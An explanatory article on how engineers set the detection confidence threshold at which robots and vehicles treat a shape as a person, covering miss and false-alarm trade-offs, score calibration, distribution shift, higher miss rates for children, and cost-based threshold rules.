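# Choosing the detection confidence at which a robot must treat something as human

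## How a robot decides that something is a person

Robots that move among people, from self-driving cars to factory arms, follow protective rules that require them to slow down, stop or keep away when a person is or may be present. A robot has to infer whether a person is present from its sensor data, using a program called a detector. For each possible person, the detector outputs a location and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Someone has to choose the detection threshold, which is the lowest score at which the robot acts as if a person is there. If the threshold is 0.5, the robot treats a pedestrian with a score of 0.52 as a person but ignores one with a score of 0.48.

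Whoever sets the confidence threshold decides, within the limits of the detector, how many people the robot will fail to protect and how often it will stop when no one is there. Engineers nonetheless tend to treat the threshold as one setting among many; *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) describes it as a "configuration parameter".

### From sensor reading to protective rule

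Take a woman who steps off the kerb twenty metres ahead of a car. A camera records her as a patch of coloured pixels. A lidar, a sensor that times the reflections of laser pulses, records her as a small cluster of points in space. The car's computer feeds these records into a neural network, which engineers have trained on a large set of examples with the right answers marked. The network returns candidate boxes. Each box has a position, a class label such as pedestrian, car or truck, and a confidence score, which Fraunhofer IKS's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*, an overview from a German research institute, describes as a measure of how likely the label is to be correct. (Whether a score of 0.7 really goes with being right 70% of the time is a separate matter, known as calibration.)

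One pedestrian usually produces several overlapping boxes. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box of each overlapping group and drops the others. Only then does the threshold come in. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, write the step as

D(c) = { R ∈ D : p(R) > c }

where D is the set of boxes left after the clean-up, p(R) is the score of box R, and c is the threshold. The boxes in D(c) go on to the software that plans the car's movements, where the protective rule finally applies: pedestrian in the path, so brake. The software discards every other box, including any box on the woman whose score was too low.

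### Two errors, one threshold

A miss occurs when a person is present but the robot does not treat them as a person. A false alarm occurs when the robot reacts protectively to a person or obstacle that is not there. Most published tests run the detector without connecting it to brakes, so researchers instead count a bounding box that matches no real person or obstacle as a false alarm.

To count misses and false alarms, researchers compare the detector's boxes with boxes that human annotators have drawn around each real pedestrian. Feifel and colleagues count a detector's box as a hit if the area it shares with an annotator's box is more than half of the area the two boxes cover together. The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of people present. False alarms have no similar total to be divided by, because any image contains infinitely many boxes with no person in them,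 as *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* points out. Researchers therefore report false alarms per image, or precision, which is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. A threshold's operating point is the miss rate and false-alarm rate it produces.

If the threshold is lowered from 0.5 to 0.2 with the same detector and test images, every box that passed before still passes, and boxes with scores between 0.2 and 0.5 now pass too. Some of the added boxes are on real people, so misses fall, while others are on signposts and shadows, so false alarms rise. Because no box is removed, misses cannot rise and false alarms cannot fall. The detector is no better at telling people from signposts; the new threshold is just a different point on a curve fixed by the detector and its sensor. *Beyond Fixed Thresholds and Domain-Specific Benchmarks for Explainable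 Multi-Task Classification* (2026) plots such curves for a driving system at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and finds the same trade-off.

Choosing a threshold means trading missed people against false detections, because some real people score lower than objects such as signposts. *Deep Learning-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives examples of both errors. In one street scene, the detector YOLOv5 missed a group of pedestrians on the right of the image until the threshold was lowered to 50%. In another, a different detector, Faster R-CNN, reported a pedestrian with 89% confidence in the middle of the image, where there was nobody. Any threshold low enough to be practical would have accepted that false detection.

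Lowering the threshold also has a limit, because it can only recover people for whom the detector has produced a box. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. With the threshold at zero, so that every box counted, the detectors still missed between 1.2% and 15.1% of them. Many of those people were partly hidden or far away. Feifel and colleagues looked only at the 348 pedestrians in their test images who were in clear view within about 22 metres, roughly the distance a car needs for an emergency stop from 30 km/h. At a threshold of 0.01, seven of the 44 detectors still missed one.

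Such a low miss rate came with many false detections. Feifel and colleagues found the threshold at which each detector missed the fewest of these nearby pedestrians, then counted its "ghost detections", which are false boxes with no connection to any real pedestrian. Even the best detector produced 0.48 ghosts per image, or about one for every two images, and a car's camera takes many images a second.

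Only a better detector or a better sensor can reduce both misses and false alarms at once. In the European test, raising the threshold from zero to 0.75 increased the miss rate of Cascade R-CNN from 1.2% to 10.8%, and that of the small general-purpose version of YOLOv12 from 5.9% to 62%. Khoshkdahan and colleagues give no false-alarm counts, so we can't tell from these figures alone whether Cascade R-CNN is the better detector or simply puts out more boxes. But the effect of a threshold clearly depends on the detector, since Cascade R-CNN at 0.75 missed a smaller share of people than YOLOv12 at 0.25. It can also differ between two copies of one design. Feifel and colleagues trained each of their four designs eleven times from different random starting points, and the best threshold varied greatly from one run to the next. A standard that required "a threshold of 0.5" would therefore guarantee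 very little about a detector's error rates.

### PointPillars at five thresholds

An experiment at Intel's laboratory in Karlsruhe measured the trade-off between detecting more objects and raising more false alarms. Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Perception*, trained a lidar-only detector, first described in *PointPillars* (2018), on recordings published by the ride-hailing company Lyft. They then tested it on frames held back from the training, counting only the 3,046 objects on the road within 36 metres ahead of the car and 8.5 metres to the side. The last column below, calculated from the published counts, shows the number of additional false alarms for each additional object detected, compared with the row above.

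| Threshold | Objects missed | Miss rate | False alarms | Extra false alarms per extra object found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 542 | 17.8% | 0 | – |
| 0.5 | 90 | 3.0% | 9 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 34 | 1.1% | 45 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 0.7% | 115 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.6% | 224 | 55 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 cut the missed objects from 90 to 20 and raised the false alarms from 9 to 115. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many false alarms one is willing to accept to avoid one miss. This number, known as the cost ratio, can't be determined from the table. The number of false alarms added for each extra object detected rises unevenly as the threshold falls. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 added almost no false alarms, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 added 109 and detected only two more objects.

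Small changes in the threshold can also matter more than the totals suggest. In one scene, changing it by 0.1 determined whether the detector reported a truck directly in front of the car. At thresholds of 0.3 and below, most of the missed objects were partly hidden behind others, and Buerkle and colleagues did not think missing them would cause a safety problem. However, at 0.3 the detector also missed a cyclist in plain view.

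The experiment is only an illustration. PointPillars is an old detector. The 3,046 objects include cars and trucks as well as people, so 0.7% is not a miss rate for pedestrians. The scoring was generous, since any overlap between the detector's box and the real object counted as a hit. The test frames also came from the same drives as the training frames, which probably makes the detector look better than it would on a road it has never been trained on. Newer detectors should show a similar trade-off, but with different numbers.

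Buerkle and colleagues call the threshold of 0.5 "conservative" because the detector then reports only what it scores highly, but a few paragraphs later they use the same word for the setting of another system that misses the least. When an engineer calls a threshold conservative, it helps to ask whether it is meant to limit false detections or missed people.

Buerkle and colleagues added a monitor, a second channel that checks the lidar data for anything standing up from the road surface and uses a camera to help with doubtful cases. With the monitor, PointPillars at a threshold of 0.5 missed 4 objects and gave 62 false alarms, fewer of each than PointPillars alone at 0.2. The comparison is a little rough because the monitor's false alarms are clusters of grid cells, not boxes. The gain came from the extra information, and no choice of threshold could have produced it. However, the monitor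 can only establish that something is in the way, not that it is human, which limits its use for rules about people.

### A rule without a number

The rule "Do not endanger a human" does not specify how probable it must be that something is human. If the detection threshold is 0.5 and a worker half hidden behind a pallet scores 0.35, the robot arm keeps moving. Its logs record no violation, because the rule applies to people and the software detected none. The threshold therefore determines when the rule applies, so raising it can weaken the rule considerably without any change to the wording. This is also true of rules that developers write for robots in ordinary language.

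*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) describes a specification for a factory hall where workers, fixed robot arms and driverless transport carts share the floor. An arm must make a safety stop when the detector finds a person nearby, but it carries on when the detector finds a cart, since a collision between two machines is not a safety hazard. The specification allows the detector only two outputs, "a person is detected" and "no person is present", so a worker the detector misses is reported as not present.

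The top-level safety requirement in that project reads "Improbable forceful collision of robot-arm with human personnel". This limits the probability of a collision, but no one can derive from it how confident the detector must be that a shape is a worker. Kurzidem and colleagues consider it impossible to derive definite performance requirements for the detector at the outset, and recommend repeated rounds of data collection, testing and correction instead. They also ask "what defines a human?", and give the lack of an exact answer as the reason for using machine learning at all. Fraunhofer IKS's overview likewise leaves the required confidence to the evaluation of the detector, and Feifel and colleagues choose theirs after training. In practice, the people who test the detector set the number late in the process, and the people who wrote the rule may never have discussed it.

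### Who else can prevent the harm

How much a miss or a false alarm matters depends on what stands behind the detector, and here three settings differ.

The first is driver assistance, which includes automatic emergency braking (AEB), in which a car brakes by itself when it predicts an imminent collision. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, holds the driver fully responsible for driving at levels 0 to 2 of its *Levels of Automation*. It also states that every vehicle now on sale in the United States needs the driver's full attention at all times. If the detector misses a pedestrian, an attentive driver can still brake. A false alarm brakes the car against the driver's judgement, and drivers complain about this phantom braking. Both facts make a high threshold easier to defend, provided that the driver is watching.

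In a level 4 driverless vehicle, the system is fully responsible for driving within a limited service area, and the people on board are passengers. Nobody is at the pedals to brake for a pedestrian the detector missed or to overrule a false alarm, so a car that stops by mistake in fast traffic may stay stopped. A threshold that suits a car with a driver is therefore no evidence of what suits a driverless car, even if both use the same detector.

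Robots that work near people can often avoid harm more easily, because an arm is usually safe when it isn't moving. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT*, a prototype for factory cells, divides the floor into three zones. The arm runs at full speed when a person is in the first zone, slows when they are in the second and stops when they are in the third. A false alarm here mainly reduces production time, which is a reason for a low threshold. But companies want such systems for the sake of production time, as a replacement for fences and light barriers, which protect people without having to recognise them.

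Stopping is harder for humanoid robots. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025) reports a talk by Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of Agility Robotics, who listed human detection among seven problems the industry must solve before humanoids can leave their enclosed work cells. Wheeled warehouse robots keep their distance and halt when someone comes too close. A humanoid has to touch things to be useful, and it must constantly balance to stay upright, so a robot that cuts its power in response to a false alarm could fall on a person it had not detected.

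## What a confidence score says, and when it is wrong

A threshold of 0.7 means "act when at least 70% sure" only if the detector is calibrated. Detectors are rarely calibrated straight after training, so the same threshold can be strict in one robot and lax in another.

### Why a raw score is not a probability

The network gives each box a number with no upper or lower limit, and a fixed formula, usually the sigmoid function, converts it to a score between 0 and 1. The formula makes the score look like a probability, whether or not boxes with that score are right that often. Training pushes the scores towards the truth, but only on the training images. The network processes these many times and can end up getting nearly all of them right, so scores close to 0 or 1 fit them well. It makes more mistakes on new images, but its scores stay almost as extreme. According to *Uncertainty Calibration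 and its Application to Object Detection* (2023), modern networks tend to be too confident. Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Can We Trust You?*, found uncalibrated probabilities in a lidar detector as well, so the problem isn't limited to cameras.

Confidence scales also differ between detectors. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, tested two detectors on the same everyday photographs and found the threshold at which each made the smallest overall error. It was about 0.70 for Faster R-CNN and about 0.30 for ATSS. At those thresholds, both detectors reported about six objects per image, compared with a true average of 7.3.

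### Measuring the gap

Researchers measure calibration by sorting a detector's boxes into bins by score and comparing each bin's average score with the share of its boxes that are correct. The numbers below are invented and describe 1,000 boxes labelled "person", each checked by an annotator.

| Scores in the bin | Boxes | Average score | Really people | Share real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
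| 0.3–0.5 | 200 | 0.40 | 60 | 30% | 10 points |
| 0.5–0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 84 | 42% | 18 points |
| 0.7–0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 130 | 65% | 15 points |
| 0.9–1.0 | 400 | 0.95 | 364 | 91% | 4 points |

The calibration error is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the boxes:

error = Σ (boxes in bin ÷ all boxes) × |average score − share real|

Here that gives 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 18 + 0.2 × 15 + 0.4 × 4, or about 10 points. Real detectors can do worse. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) reports 12.8 points for Deformable DETR, a widely studied detector, on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs.

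Underconfidence is more dangerous than overconfidence. If shapes scored 0.4 are people 70% of the time, a robot with a threshold of 0.5 ignores them even though they are probably people. The invented detector is overconfident, so a team that set its threshold at 0.6, meaning to react only to shapes at least 60% likely to be people, would also react to shapes that are only about 42% likely to be people. The robot would be more protective than the team intended and would raise more false alarms.

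The result also depends on what counts as correct. A detection usually counts as correct only if its box overlaps the object by at least 50%, so a box that overlaps a pedestrian by 48% counts as false even though someone is there. Kuzucu and colleagues prefer to match the score to the overlap. A calibrated score of 0.7 then means that the box should overlap a real object by about 70%, not that there is a 70% chance a person is present. A protective rule depends on the chance that a person is present, so anyone told that a detector is calibrated should ask what its scores are calibrated to.

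### Repairing the scores

Engineers can correct the scores without retraining the network. They run the finished detector on images that were not used in training and record each box's score and whether the box was right. They then use these pairs to fit a function that turns a raw score into a corrected one. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) points out that the training images are unsuitable for fitting this function.

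Platt scaling uses a function with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

corrected score = σ(a · σ⁻¹(raw score) + b)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, and its inverse σ⁻¹ recovers the number the network produced before the sigmoid was applied. A fitting program then picks the a and b that make the recorded outcomes most likely. With a = 1 and b = −0.7, which roughly suit the invented table, a score of 0.60 becomes 0.43 and a score of 0.95 becomes 0.90. Temperature scaling, a simpler and more common method, leaves out b. It can't change a score of 0.5, because σ⁻¹(0.5) is zero, so it doesn't help if only a third of the boxes scored 0.5 are people. On street scenes from the Cityscapes collection, Kuzucu and colleagues got an error of 12.7 without b and 9.6 with it, using their overlap-based measure.

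Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw score should never lead to a lower corrected one. The program sorts the boxes by score and starts with each box as its own group, with a value of 1 if the box is right and 0 if it is wrong. Wherever a group has a higher average than the next higher-scoring group, the program merges the two and gives them their joint average, repeating this until no such pair is left. For example, if four neighbouring groups of equal size have averages of 30%, 45%, 40% and 70%, the middle two merge, and the corrected scores are 30%, 42.5%, 42.5% and 70%.

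Neither method reverses the order of any two boxes. A threshold on the corrected scores therefore keeps the same boxes as some threshold on the raw scores, and the trade-off between misses and false alarms does not change. The correction makes the scores meaningful without making the detector any better at finding people.

When recalibration changes a detector's scores, the threshold has to change too. In the example, a pedestrian with a raw score of 0.60 passes a threshold of 0.5, but her corrected score of 0.43 does not. A team that recalibrates an overconfident detector and leaves the threshold at 0.5 will miss more people than before. For this reason, Kuzucu and colleagues choose a new threshold after recalibrating.

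Recalibration works well when the held-out images resemble those the detector will process in use. On COCO, isotonic regression cut Deformable DETR's calibration error from 12.8 to 1.3. When Kuzucu and colleagues fitted the same kind of correction on photographs from another collection, the error rose to 14.2, higher than with no correction.

Some researchers build calibration into the training instead. *Beyond Classification* (2023) adds the calibration error to the quantity that training minimises, and reports lower errors for several detectors. Kuzucu and colleagues tested a leading method of this type, Cal-DETR, and got an error of 8.7, compared with 1.3 from isotonic regression. They also found that earlier comparisons had favoured Cal-DETR by measuring at a threshold of 0.30. At the other thresholds they tried, even temperature scaling beat it. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) accepts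 their result but defends training-time methods for cases where the labels "right" and "wrong" are faulty, because rescaling the scores afterwards can't undo training on bad labels. Its example is people in infrared drone images, who are so small that the overlap measure becomes unreliable.

### What calibration leaves out

The error formula averages over the boxes that the detector outputs, so it doesn't count a person without a box. A detector that found only one pedestrian in ten would still have perfect calibration if it scored those detections accurately. Of the 14 detectors that Kuzucu and colleagues recalibrated, Co-DETR had the best scores afterwards, and about 90% of its boxes were correct, but it still missed 22.7% of the objects at its chosen threshold. Some of these objects will have had boxes that scored too low, and a lower threshold would recover them. Others may have had no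 box at any score, and neither recalibration nor a lower threshold can recover those.

Meaningless boxes can even improve a detector's calibration figure. Oksuz and colleagues added dummy boxes to a detector's output, each one pixel in size with a score of zero. A dummy never matches a real object, so its score of zero is exactly right. The calibration error fell as the number of dummies grew, although the detector had found nothing new. A calibration figure is therefore worth little unless it covers only the boxes that score above the robot's threshold.

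Fog shows how far calibration and detection can come apart. Kuzucu and colleagues trained Deformable DETR on clear Cityscapes scenes and fitted isotonic regression on held-out clear scenes. They then tested it on other clear scenes, on scenes with computer-generated fog, and on scenes that they had degraded with other common kinds of image corruption. For detection they used a combined measure:

detection error = (false boxes + misses + placement errors) ÷ (false boxes + misses + hits)

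Each hit adds a placement error between 0 and 1, depending on how badly its box fits. The table gives both errors as percentages, and lower is better.

| Test scenes | Calibration error, raw scores | Calibration error, corrected | Detection error, raw scores | Detection error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 20.3 | 9.0 | 57.2 | 56.8 |
| Fog | 18.5 | 10.0 | 69.4 | 69.5 |
| Other corruptions | 21.4 | 16.4 | 80.2 | 80.5 |

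The correction carried over surprisingly well from clear scenes to fog, where it nearly halved the calibration error. Detection was still about 12 points worse in fog, with or without the correction, so someone who looked only at the calibration columns could wrongly conclude that the detector copes with fog. The detection measure combines misses with false boxes and badly placed ones, so it can't be used to work out how many more people the detector missed. The fog was also generated, and real fog may behave differently.

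### Taking a threshold into new conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers tuned a detector and those in which it operates. Oksuz and colleagues trained the detector Faster R-CNN on a collection of driving images, nuImages, and chose a threshold for each type of object using held-out images from the same collection. When they ran the detector with the same thresholds on 45,000 images from another collection, BDD100K, the detection error rose from 54.3 to 73.1.

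Most of the detector's errors were misses. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) reports that the detector in that study missed 58.1% of the objects, while 13.2% of its boxes were false. That is very roughly nine missed objects for every false box, even though the formula behind the thresholds counts the two errors equally. Correcting the scores cut the calibration error from 26.5 to 9.8 but did not change the detection error. A shift like this is also hard to notice from inside the car, because misses leave no trace, whereas a false alarm makes the car brake.

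Taylor and colleagues ran a similar test with a newer detector, YOLOv8x. They used clear daytime images to set a threshold at which it would miss at most 20% of objects on average. At night, it missed 28% to 36% at the same threshold. In a second set of images, with a single threshold for fog, rain, snow and sand, it missed 25.1% of the objects in fog. Calibrating a separate threshold for each condition brought the misses back under 20%. These are early results from an unfinished project, and the objects include vehicles as well as people, but the results are consistent with the older study.

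Confidence scores give some warning that a scene is unfamiliar. Oksuz and colleagues defined uncertainty as one minus the score and averaged it over the three most confident boxes in each image. With Faster R-CNN, images containing no road users had higher uncertainty than driving images in about 97% of pairs. In a test on everyday photographs, uncertainty also rose as the images were more heavily corrupted. A robot could use this measure to reject an image and call for human help. But the unfamiliar images included close-ups of house numbers and pictures of animals, which are much easier to distinguish from a normal street than a foggy street is. A driverless car travelling at 50 km/h would also still have to act after rejecting an image.

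Outsiders usually don't know the scores or the threshold used in cars already on sale, so they can only test the whole vehicle. Hsu, in *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, drove eleven vehicles at 40 km/h towards a test pedestrian and counted a forward collision warning as a detection. Night-time results as a whole differed significantly from daytime ones, although those with high beams were similar to the daytime results. The same vehicle could behave inconsistently when the light or the pedestrian's orientation changed, and some vehicles took longer to detect a pedestrian who was not crossing. Other software sits between the detector and the warning, so these tests can't show how much of the variation came from the scores.

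Hsu also reviewed eight public pedestrian datasets from 2010 to 2020. Three included rain, and none included snow, fog or smoke. A team with only these datasets could not check its scores in those last three conditions.

### Different miss rates for different people

A shift can also come from who is in front of the camera. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four collections, after labelling the pedestrians by apparent gender and age. For skin tone, they used existing labels in BDD100K, the only collection with enough variety. They counted only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible. Each detector used the same settings for every group.

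| Group | People labelled | Missed, average of eight detectors | Missed by Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 19,524 | 23.8% | 5.2% |
| Children | 591 | 43.9% | 26.1% |
| Men | 8,805 | 20.3% | 3.8% |
| Women | 7,265 | 21.5% | 4.1% |
| Lighter skin | 2,724 | 30.2% | 5.9% |
| Darker skin | 789 | 29.7% | 3.3% |

The most reliable finding is the gap in miss rates between children and adults, which was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image collection. Li and colleagues describe the miss rate for children as "20.14% higher", meaning 20.14 percentage points. On average, the detectors missed children nearly twice as often as adults, and Faster R-CNN missed them five times as often. The four general-purpose detectors missed far fewer people overall than the four designed for pedestrians, but their gap between children and adults was wider. A low overall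 miss rate is therefore no evidence that a detector detects children reliably, because 97% of the people labelled by age were adults and the overall rate mostly reflects them.

At night the average miss rate rose to 63.2% for children and 37.7% for adults. The figure for children is uncertain because one of the two collections with night images contains only 68 children. By day the detectors missed men and women at almost the same rate, but at night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men.

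Skin tone made no significant difference on average, but three of the general-purpose detectors did significantly worse on people with lighter skin. These results come from a single collection from American cities with 789 darker-skinned pedestrians, so they may not hold for other detectors or places.

Older methods show a similar pattern for age. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) compared 33 of them and found miss rates 1.3 times as high for children as for adults on average, and 1.1 times as high for women as for men. The ratio for children was 1.4 among the 24 best methods.

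Li and colleagues labelled only gender, age and skin tone, so their figures don't measure how often detectors miss wheelchair users, people who are crouching or lying down, or people whose clothing hides the outline of the body. Street images are also weak evidence of how often detectors miss a worker kneeling beside a robot arm. Anyone who wants to know the miss rate for such people at a given threshold has to collect and label images of them.

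### One threshold for everyone

Using the same threshold for everyone protects different groups equally only if people in each group are equally likely to score above it. Children may score lower for two reasons, each of which needs a different fix.

Small boxes may get scores that are too low for the evidence in the image. Suppose a detector gives 1,000 boxes a score of 0.6, and 600 of them contain people. On average, the detector is perfectly calibrated at that score. But if 900 of the boxes are large and 58% of those contain people, then 78 of the 100 small ones must contain people. A threshold just above 0.6 would discard small boxes that have a 78% chance of containing a person. To correct this, *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) uses the position and size of each box as well as its score.

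The scores may also be low because the evidence is weak. A child fills fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance, and Li and colleagues found that the pedestrians their detectors missed tended to have small bounding boxes, as children do. They compared the spread of sizes but did not match children with adults of equal size in the image, so their results don't show how much of the gap is due to size. To the extent that size is the cause, even perfectly calibrated scores would be lower for children, and a common threshold would still miss more of them.

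Lowering the threshold for everyone helps in both cases, and the robot doesn't have to recognise that someone is a child. It can't add misses in any group, but whether it makes protection more equal depends on how one measures equality. For example, a hypothetical detector might miss 10 of 100 adults and 30 of 100 children at a threshold of 0.5, and 3 adults and 15 children at 0.2. The gap between the groups shrinks from 20 misses to 12, but children go from being missed three times as often as adults to five times as often. Detecting 15 more children seems to matter more than the ratio. But if the detector draws no box at all around most of the remaining 15, lowering the threshold further will add false alarms and detect almost nobody else.

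An engineer could instead lower the threshold only for small boxes close to the robot, where a child is a likely explanation and a miss would be most serious. That would avoid some of the false alarms from distant signposts, but it would need a reliable estimate of distance. It also wouldn't help the robot detect an adult in a wheelchair whose box is an ordinary size but whose score is low.

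## Setting the threshold from the costs of the two errors

If a detector is calibrated, a shape with a score of 0.05 has a 5% chance of being a person. Whether the robot should brake for it depends on how much worse it is to hit someone than to brake for nothing. Decision theory gives a simple rule for setting the threshold from that comparison.

### The rule and its assumptions

Let a false alarm cost 1 unit and a miss cost λ units, where λ is the cost ratio. Suppose a shape in the robot's path is a person with probability p. If the robot brakes, the chance that it has braked for nothing is 1 − p, so braking has an expected cost of 1 − p. If it carries on, the chance of hitting someone is p, so carrying on has an expected cost of λp. Braking is at least as good when

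1 − p ≤ λp, or equivalently p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad (λ = 1), the threshold is 50%. It falls to 9.1% at λ = 10, the example ratio in *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017), and to about 0.1% at λ = 1,000. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives the general form of the rule and points out that it can be best to act as if something is true even when it is probably false. Taylor and colleagues apply the rule to an object detector's bounding boxes.

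The rule works only if p is the true probability. Taylor and colleagues estimated probabilities from ordinary driving images and checked them in fog. Of the boxes in fog with estimated probabilities near the 9.1% threshold, 17% were real objects. A car using that threshold in fog would ignore some shapes it should brake for, given the λ its engineers chose. Very low thresholds are also hard to check. Among shapes with a true probability of 0.01%, only one in 10,000 is a person, so a team would need to label tens of thousands of them to find even a few.

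The rule also assumes that braking prevents all of the harm. If braking prevents only half of it, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + λ/2), which for λ = 1,000 is 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

A less obvious assumption is that stopping for a real person costs nothing, but the passengers lose the same few seconds whether or not anyone is there, and a driver behind is just as likely to run into the car. Elkan describes a similar mistake in a published cost table for bank loans. The table charged the bank 1 unit for refusing a customer who would have repaid and nothing for refusing one who would have defaulted, although the bank has the same cash after either refusal. Measuring every cost from the same starting point corrects the mistake. If any stop costs F and hitting a person costs M, the robot should brake when F ≤ pM, so the threshold is F/M. This is the same rule with λ = M/F − 1, because stopping for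 a person avoids M but still costs F. The correction is tiny if M is a thousand times F, but it raises the threshold from 33% to 50% if M is only twice F.

The rule allows only two actions, although a real robot could also slow down and look again. It also adds up the costs of errors, so the hundredth false stop counts as much as the first. λ should reflect the cost of failing to brake for a person, which is easily confused with the much lower cost of missing them in a single camera image. A pedestrian whose box scores too low in one image may pass the threshold in the next, a fraction of a second later.

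Teams without calibrated scores can still use λ. They run the detector on labelled images and pick the raw threshold that minimises λ × misses + false alarms, which Taylor and colleagues offer as the simpler version of their method. Of the five thresholds in Intel's lidar test, the best is 0.3 with λ = 1, 0.2 with λ = 10, and 0.1 with λ = 100.

### When people are rare

Suppose a detector examines 1,000,000 shapes in a car's path, of which 100 are people. It flags 99% of the people and 1% of everything else. That gives 99 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, so only about 1% of the flagged shapes are people.

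Whether the car should brake for flagged shapes depends on λ. The table counts total costs in units of one false alarm.

| | λ = 1,000 | λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | about 0.1% | about 2% |
| Cost of braking for every flagged shape | 9,999 + 1,000 = 10,999 | 9,999 + 50 = 10,049 |
| Cost of never braking | 100,000 | 5,000 |

Let λ be how many times worse it is to fail to brake for a person than to make a false stop. Braking and not braking are equally bad when λ is 101, because the car makes 101 false stops for each person it detects. It should therefore brake at λ = 1,000, even though 99 in 100 of its stops will be false, but not at λ = 50, even though it will then hit all 100 people unless someone else prevents it.

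When people are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms, so a high share of false stops doesn't show that a threshold is too low. The useful comparison is between λ and the number of false stops per person protected. Improving the detector is likely to change the answer more than arguing over λ. If the detector flagged only 0.1% of the other shapes, there would be about 1,000 false stops instead of 9,999, and braking would be right even at λ = 50.

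The same detector would look excellent in a test where half the shapes were people, because 99% of its flags would be correct. Elkan gives a formula for correcting probabilities when the share of positives changes, and it is simplest to apply with odds. In the balanced test, a flag means odds of 99 to 1 that the shape is a person. The road has 100 people for every 999,900 other shapes, and multiplying the odds by that ratio gives about 1 to 101. The correction assumes that people and other objects look the same in both places and differ only in how common they are. Without the correction, a team that calibrates its scores on crowded city streets and sends the car onto a motorway will overestimate p, and the car will brake more than λ justifies. If the team calibrates on a motorway and sends the car into the city, it will underestimate p, and the car will brake too little.

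Test results for braking systems need the same correction. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a last-resort brake that gave false commands in 799 of 71,497 harmless crossing trials, or 1.12%. The tests included roughly one avoidable collision for every two harmless trials. If only one in 100,000 similar encounters on real roads would end in a collision, the same error rates would produce about 1,500 false stops for each collision the brake caught. Real encounters are probably easier than test trials, so the true number may be much lower. The brake also missed 24.2% of the avoidable crossing collisions. Its designers accept this because they expect the main driving system to deal first with anything that stays visible for several scans. A back-up can reasonably use a lower λ than a system that works alone, provided that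 the main system catches what the back-up misses.

### What belongs in each cost

The main cost of a miss is injury, which depends on impact speed. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² over the last 8 metres still hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h, with a third of its initial kinetic energy. λ includes only the difference in injury between an impact at 50 km/h and one at 29 km/h, because braking can't prevent the rest.

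Steering may also prevent the harm. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores each miss by how hard the car would have to brake or swerve to avoid a collision. In one scene, the detector missed a vehicle ahead for 38 frames. Avoiding it would have required braking at 10 m/s², the maximum on the scale, or a gentle lane change at about 0.5 m/s². If the next lane was free, the miss was much less serious than the braking figure suggests.

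The harm from a false alarm can range from a few seconds' delay to a death. The most serious result on the road is a rear-end collision. If a car brakes suddenly and the driver behind brakes equally hard after a delay, the gap between them shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the delay. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, a drop of 15 mph shortens the gap by 10 metres, and a full stop from 70 mph shortens it by 47. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) adds that the delays accumulate along a line of cars, so the first follower may stop in time while one further back does not. Counting only collisions with the car that braked would therefore understate the harm.

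Braking for a false alarm can hurt people inside the vehicle, who may be standing in a bus or holding a hot drink. It also delays them and everyone behind them, and in a factory a needless stop reduces output. Lost trust is harder to measure. A driver who switches the system off after several false alarms loses its protection on every later trip, so false alarms can lead to future misses. The calculation should include those misses, but engineers would need data on how many drivers switch the system off, and they could also reduce that number by giving drivers less reason to do so.

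Leaving out one of these costs can change a design considerably. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes an entry in a simulated driving contest that penalises front and side collisions but not being hit from behind. An early version of its emergency brake triggered at least a second before 38 of 41 front collisions, but it also triggered in 29 of 46 sampled runs that needed no braking. The contest rewards such cautious braking, but according to the paper, it would be a severe hazard on a real road if it caused rear-end collisions.

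### How often hard braking hurts someone

The most useful figures in NHTSA's files on suspected vehicle defects concern Cruise, which operated driverless cars. NHTSA (2024) counted 7,632 hard-braking events and found that Cruise vehicles contributed to 10 crashes. Four of these crashes involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist, and caused an injury. In its recall notice, Cruise mentioned errors in predicting the path of road users following close behind.

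NHTSA (2026) investigated phantom braking in Teslas using cruise control or more advanced driver assistance and found no crashes, despite reports of it in 25,900 vehicles. In the typical complaint, the car slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, and drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override it. The phantom braking was separate from the cars' emergency braking.

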